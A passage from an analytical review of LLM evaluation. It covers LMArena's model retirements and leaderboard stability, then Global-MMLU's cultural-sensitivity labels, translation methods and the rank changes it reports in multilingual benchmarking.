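The overall difference between licence groups is modest. The main text reports that 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. (The appendix implies the reverse order for the last two.) The difference in silent removals is much larger:

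- About 50% of proprietary models had become inactive without notice, and another 30% were officially retired.
- Among open-weight models, 86.6% had become inactive without notice and only 2.4% were officially retired.
- Among open-source models, 87.8% had become inactive without notice.

Open models were therefore much more likely to be removed without an announcement, but only slightly more likely to be removed at all. These percentages don't account for the models' age or quality, so they can't show whether LMArena treated similar models differently. Many of the removals may have followed from its sampling policy. LMArena gets a limited number of votes each day, and if new models, private variants and the top 10 get more of them, other models get fewer.

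### What removal can do to the scores

The more the prompts change after a model is retired, the more outdated its score becomes. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that languages other than English rose from 23.9% of prompts in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model unusually good at Russian would have benefited only if it had stayed on the site.

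"The Leaderboard Illusion" shows how this could distort a ranking by simulating four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from task 1, where D was the weakest model and lost to B 90% of the time. The next 1,000 came mostly from task 2, where D beat B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time, but lost to A 80% of the time. The simulation ranked the models twice, once with D present throughout and once with D removed after the first 1,000 battles.

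Removing D lowered the ranks of A and D and raised those of B and C, which changed the order even among the models that stayed on the site. D could no longer win comparisons on task 2, where it was strong. B and C avoided many likely losses, and A missed many likely wins.

A second simulation tested the effect of some pairs of models never meeting. It had seven models, with true scores from 1,000 to 1,450, and 2,000 battles. The calculated ranking matched the true one when every model could meet every other, but it put the four weakest models in the wrong order when only certain pairs could meet.

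The two simulations show that removing models can cause errors, but neither measures the error on the real Arena. In the first, the authors chose a model that went from worst to second best when the task changed, whereas real models that are good at one kind of prompt are often good at others. In the second, they chose which battles to prohibit, and they did not show that the Arena's network had split into separate groups. Old battles also still connect models after one of them leaves. LMArena confirmed in August 2025 that its calculation includes battles with models no longer on the leaderboard.

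Changing prompts are a harder problem to fix, and LMArena has added to it. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary one-model chats. These battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. LMArena corrects for two biases it found in the new votes, one of which favours the answer on the left. But a model that was retired before these battles began has no votes from them, and weighting the existing votes cannot replace the missing ones.

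Singh and co-authors recommend retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each licence group once the scores have settled. This would keep strong open models on the site, but it could also mean retiring a proprietary model that scores higher than some of the remaining open models. They also want clearer criteria for retirement. LMArena's policy at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. Readers couldn't tell whether one condition was enough, or which price applied to models that LMArena hosted for free.

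LMArena has adopted part of this advice. Since June 2025 it has promised a public list of every model it retires from battles. It has not adopted the quotas, and its criteria for retiring a model still include whether there is a newer model in the same series and whether a rival is better and cheaper. The list also covers only models LMArena has formally retired, although the authors had asked it to include any model the site no longer shows regularly.

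### How stable the rankings are

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), a later independent study, examines whether the Arena's top models represent the preferences of different groups of users. It covered the 20 highest-ranked models and treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users with its own ranking. It then simulated users whose preferences varied around their group's ranking. A shortlist of top models failed the test if a sufficiently large group of users would prefer an alternative to it. When users within each group largely agreed, the Arena's top four and top five both failed. With more variation only the top five failed, and with the most variation every shortlist passed.

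This is a different problem from noise, and more votes would not solve it. A single ranking averages over people who want different things, so the mix of prompts partly determines which model ranks first. That supports the authors' concern about changing prompts, although the study did not examine retired models.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests how much model rankings depend on individual votes. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes replaced one version of GPT-4 at the top with another. LMArena's other leaderboards were less sensitive. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes for models that read images and 18 of 10,501 for web development. On MT-bench, a separate test with a fixed set of questions, it required removing 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%.

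The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so the result doesn't mean that losing two random votes would usually change the leader. It also involved two versions of GPT-4 that were almost tied. Confidence intervals should reveal many such near-ties, but not all of them. In some datasets, a method that accounted for sampling error still identified a single leader, but removing a small fraction of the votes ended that model's sole lead.

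## Global-MMLU and cultural bias in translated tests

Developers often test a model in other languages by translating MMLU, the English multiple-choice exam, and comparing the scores. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) distinguish two problems with this method. A translation may be wrong or unclear, so that a model fails a question it could have answered. A question may also assume knowledge of a particular culture, which even a perfect translation would not fix.

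One MMLU question that annotators labelled culturally sensitive is "What was the key difference between US expansion pre- and post-1865?" It tests knowledge of American history even when translated perfectly into Yoruba. A question they labelled culturally agnostic describes a factory that measures 30 ball bearings each morning and stops the machine if their average size is off. Test-takers must say what a Type II error, or failing to notice a real fault, would lead to. The answer, that the factory goes on making bearings of the wrong size, is the same in every country.

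Other translated tests have the same problem. One translated question in *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2025) asks, in Kyrgyz, for the average life expectancy in the United States.

### How annotators labelled the questions

Singh and colleagues recruited 200 professional and volunteer annotators to review 2,850 of MMLU's English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. The annotators tagged questions that required cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge to answer correctly, and chose the relevant culture or region from a list. Three to ten people reviewed each question. The researchers kept a tag if at least half of the question's reviewers had applied it, and called a question culturally sensitive if it had any of the three tags.

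The annotators' instructions defined these categories broadly. Geographical knowledge included miles, gallons and a Creative Commons licence, while cultural knowledge included Hume's philosophy and logical fallacies. The rules of football and the theory of evolution counted as universal. Other researchers could reasonably treat logical fallacies as universal too, and would then find fewer sensitive questions.

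Annotators disagreed most about the subject "moral scenarios", although all 50 of its questions ended up in the sensitive group. Global-MMLU explains that the instruction in these questions refers to moral standards in the US. This repeated phrase may therefore account for about 6% of all sensitive questions.

Global-MMLU also copies the English labels to the other 41 languages, which doesn't always work. One economics question has a dialect tag because it mentions a "Mom & Pop" business. A translator could write "small family business", and the question would no longer require knowledge of American English.

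### How much of the exam is Western

The annotators labelled 792 of the 2,850 questions, or 28%, as culturally sensitive. The proportion varied greatly by subject:

| Subject group | Questions reviewed | Culturally sensitive | Share of the sensitive set | Share of the agnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 (2%) | 3% | 45% |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 (68%) | 56% | 10% |
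| Social sciences | 600 | 208 (35%) | 26% | 19% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 (5%) | 2% | 16% |
| Business | 200 | 36 (18%) | 5% | 8% |
| Other | 100 | 64 (64%) | 8% | 2% |

(The paper's text gives 30 sensitive questions in science, technology and mathematics, or about 3%, but only the 23 in its table fits the total of 792.)

Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, followed by South Asian culture with 4%. African cultures accounted for 1.1%. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region tags and Europe for 20.4%, or 84.9% together. Of the questions on Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States.

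The introduction goes further and states that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures. The published version, *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), repeats the claim. But the 28% includes questions about any culture or region, such as India or Egypt. About 45% of the sensitive questions had a culture tag and 67% had a region tag; some had both. If the Western shares of the tags apply throughout, roughly 24% of the sample depended on Western culture or on knowledge of North America or Europe, so the claim is too high by only about four percentage points.

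A question about the United States can be worth asking in Hindi, since Hindi speakers may want to know about American law and a good model should be able to tell them. But it is a problem to treat the score as a measure of how well a model serves Hindi speakers, because by the same arithmetic, only about 14 of the 2,850 questions were about South Asian culture.

### Building the test in 42 languages

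The authors first put all 14,042 questions through Google Translate in 41 languages. They avoided using a chatbot for this because language models tend to favour text that they generated themselves, which could have given one of the tested models an advantage. They then improved the translations where they could:

- Paid professionals edited the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions.
- For ten more languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba, the authors used human translations that OpenAI had already released.
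- Volunteers edited questions in 11 languages, including Russian, Turkish and Amharic.
- The remaining 16 languages have only machine translations.

Volunteers edited an average of 362 questions in each of the 11 languages, and a language needed only 50 human-translated questions to qualify. Most questions in those languages are therefore still unedited machine translations.

Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the sensitive questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Models generally did better on the human translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well a model understands Yoruba as people write it. Yoruba was the only language in the comparison with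 little digital text to train on.

Global-MMLU Lite is a smaller version for languages in which people had translated or checked every question. It originally had 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in each of 15 languages, or 6,000 in total. Cohere's *Global MMLU* page now describes a third version with 23 languages and lists Oriya, Hungarian, Tajik, Slovak, Czech and Italian as additions. The page still gives the size as 6,000 questions, although 23 languages with 400 questions each would total 9,200.

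### How 14 models ranked in 2024

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but the results are the paper's evidence that cultural content affects which models rank higher.

Global-MMLU ranks the models in each language on all 2,850 labelled questions, and then separately on the 2,058 culturally agnostic and 792 culturally sensitive ones. On average, 5.7 of the 14 models had a different rank on the sensitive questions than on the full set, compared with 3.4 on the agnostic ones.

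Global-MMLU also adds up how many places all the models moved, which comes to 7.3 on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.7 on the culturally agnostic ones. The average model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions. The published version calls the 7.3 total "an average shift of 7.3 positions", which could suggest that a typical model moved halfway down the table. Some models moved further than average, with reported shifts of up to five places in low-resource languages.

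Cohere's Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rank higher on the culturally sensitive questions. The company therefore has some interest in developers reporting that score separately, as it had in the reforms it proposed for the Arena.

### Whether culture caused the changes

The sensitive questions would probably have produced more rank changes even if culture had no effect, because of how the authors made the comparison. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a model's score on the full set is

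full score = 0.72 × agnostic score + 0.28 × sensitive score.

The full score is always closer to the agnostic score than to the sensitive score because there are 2.6 times as many agnostic questions. Suppose a model gets 60% of the agnostic questions right and 64% of the sensitive ones. Its full score is 61.1%, which is 1.1 points from the agnostic score and 2.9 points from the sensitive score. The second gap is always 2.6 times the first. A random split into groups of the same sizes would give the same ratio. Ranks do not move in exact proportion to scores, but larger gaps give models more chances to overtake each other.

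Scores on the smaller set are also noisier. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points with 792 questions and 1.1 with 2,058.

The two sets also cover different subjects, which makes the results harder to interpret. Humanities and social sciences make up 82% of the sensitive set, while science, technology, mathematics and medicine make up 61% of the agnostic set. A model that is relatively good at mathematics will fall in the rankings on the sensitive questions even if it knows as much about American culture as other models. The smallest Qwen model fell in 11 of the 16 languages in the main results table and rose in none. This could be because it knew less about Western culture, or because it was better at science than at history.

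The pattern across languages doesn't clearly point to culture either. In English, where translation plays no part, four models changed rank on each set. On the sensitive questions, 12 models changed rank in Chinese and nine in Portuguese, but only two in Bengali. If distance from Western culture caused the changes, one would expect more of them in Bengali than in Portuguese. (This is not decisive, because rankings are also harder to upset in languages where the models differ widely in ability.)

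### What the Lite version adds

On the full set, models did better on the culturally sensitive questions than on the culturally agnostic ones. The large open-weight models averaged 66.8% on the sensitive questions and 61.6% on the agnostic ones. On Lite, models did worse on the sensitive questions.

The mix of subjects explains how both can be true. Suppose that sensitive questions are four points harder than agnostic ones in every subject, and that a model scores as follows:

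| | Agnostic questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| History | 70% | 66% |
| Science | 50% | 46% |

If history makes up 90% of the sensitive set and 20% of the agnostic set, the model scores 64% on the sensitive set and 54% on the agnostic set. The sensitive questions then look ten points easier, although they are harder in both subjects.

For Global-MMLU Lite, Singh and colleagues dropped the 14 subjects that had only culturally sensitive or only culturally agnostic questions. They took five of each kind from most of the remaining subjects. Because the subjects are matched, the lower scores on sensitive questions are better evidence that cultural content makes a question harder.

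The sensitive questions in Lite also affect some languages more than others. The standard deviation of a model's scores across languages averaged about 10 points on the sensitive half and 8 on the agnostic half. Both halves have 200 questions, so their size can't explain the difference. This supports the authors' view that a model's command of Western cultural knowledge depends on the language of the question.

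The evidence on rankings is weaker. The authors write that rankings on Lite remained more volatile on the sensitive questions, but a rough count of their results for seven models suggests that changes were about as common on the agnostic half. In German, three models changed rank on the agnostic questions and two on the sensitive ones. In French, two changed rank on the agnostic questions and five on the sensitive ones. The extra rank changes on the full set may therefore have come mostly from differences in size and subject between its sensitive and agnostic subsets.

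Even Lite doesn't isolate culture completely. Humanities questions are the longest in MMLU, and long questions may be harder to translate well. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) studied machine translations of MMLU in 20 European languages and found that longer ones received lower scores from an automatic quality measure, with correlations from about −0.4 to −0.7. Sensitive questions may also be longer than agnostic ones within the same subject, and Lite does not control for this. The automatic measure could be biased against long texts, so native readers would need to check the result.

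A better control would match sensitive and agnostic questions by subject, length and difficulty in English. Researchers could then compare the rank changes with those from many random splits of the same size. If the sensitive questions still changed the rankings more than random splits did, culture would be the most likely cause. Singh and colleagues matched only the subjects and reported no random splits.

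### Separating language from culture

*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on questions about several cultures in several languages and found that they do better when the culture in a question matches the language. A Hindi test mainly about the United States could therefore underestimate how well a model answers questions about India in Hindi.

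Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked a single model, Qwen3-14B, more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions in English and five other languages. Accuracy varied significantly with the language. To check whether any small change to a prompt would have the same effect, they added random strings of text instead. Accuracy fell, but it did not vary between strings the way it had between languages. Translation errors could still explain part of the difference between languages.

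Both results support the main idea behind Global-MMLU, that a test's language and its cultural content need separate attention. They also point to a limit of relabelling MMLU, since the sensitive subset can measure how well a model answers mostly Western questions in Hindi but not how well it answers Indian ones.

### Translated tests and tests written in each language

Translation is still the usual way to build multilingual tests. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues examined 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each language version of a dataset separately, they found that 56% were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted.

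Translation errors also remain common enough to matter. Thellmann and colleagues checked five English benchmarks translated with DeepL. In HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the best continuation of a passage, 327 of the 10,042 original questions had lost answer options in at least one language. In MMLU, content was missing from only 678 of about 281,000 translated questions, or 0.2%. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, typical MMLU translations scored between 0.83 and 0.94 depending on the language, compared with 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag. MMLU is thus one of the easier benchmarks to translate, so its cultural content is a relatively larger part of the problem.

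*MMLU-ProX* (2025) used several language models to translate questions, then had experts review the wording, terminology and cultural relevance. It tested 36 models and found that performance fell markedly in low-resource languages, especially African ones.

The alternative to translating a test is to build one from local material. GreekMMLU has 21,805 questions in 45 subjects from Greek exams, according to a description of the dataset on AlphaNeural. INCLUDE, which Singh co-authored, collects local exam questions in 44 languages. Such tests avoid translation errors and can cover the laws, history and customs that people in a country need to know. They do not necessarily contain much about local culture, since a question written in Greek can be about any country.

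The main drawback of native tests is that their scores are harder to compare across languages. If a model gets 80% on a Greek exam and 60% on a Kyrgyz one, the Kyrgyz exam may just be harder. Translated tests use the same questions in every language, so they better show whether a model loses ability when the language changes. Native tests also take more work, and Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the most culturally grounded benchmarks usually cover few languages. KyrgyzLLM-Bench includes both native and translated questions, which seems a sensible compromise because the two kinds measure different things.

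Uppadhyay and colleagues also warn about leaked test questions. A model trained on MMLU's English questions and answers may do better on the translations too, even if the translations never leaked. Global-MMLU has this weakness because it keeps MMLU's original questions. New local questions would reduce this risk, although old exam papers may also be online.

### Reporting the two scores separately

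Singh and colleagues recommend that developers use Global-MMLU instead of plain machine translations of MMLU and report scores on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions separately. They acknowledge that labelling the existing questions does not fill the gap in cultural coverage, because they added no new questions about other cultures.

Reporting separate scores takes little extra work, because the labels come with the dataset. But the labels cover only a fifth of the full test, so a developer who runs all 14,042 questions can't split the overall score in two. Global-MMLU Lite suits this better, since it keeps the subjects roughly equal. On the full set, a higher score on the culturally sensitive questions may only mean that a model is better at history than at physics.

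It is unclear how many developers follow the advice. Cohere advertises that "frontier labs" use the full test, but it does not name them, give their scores or say whether they report the two subsets separately.
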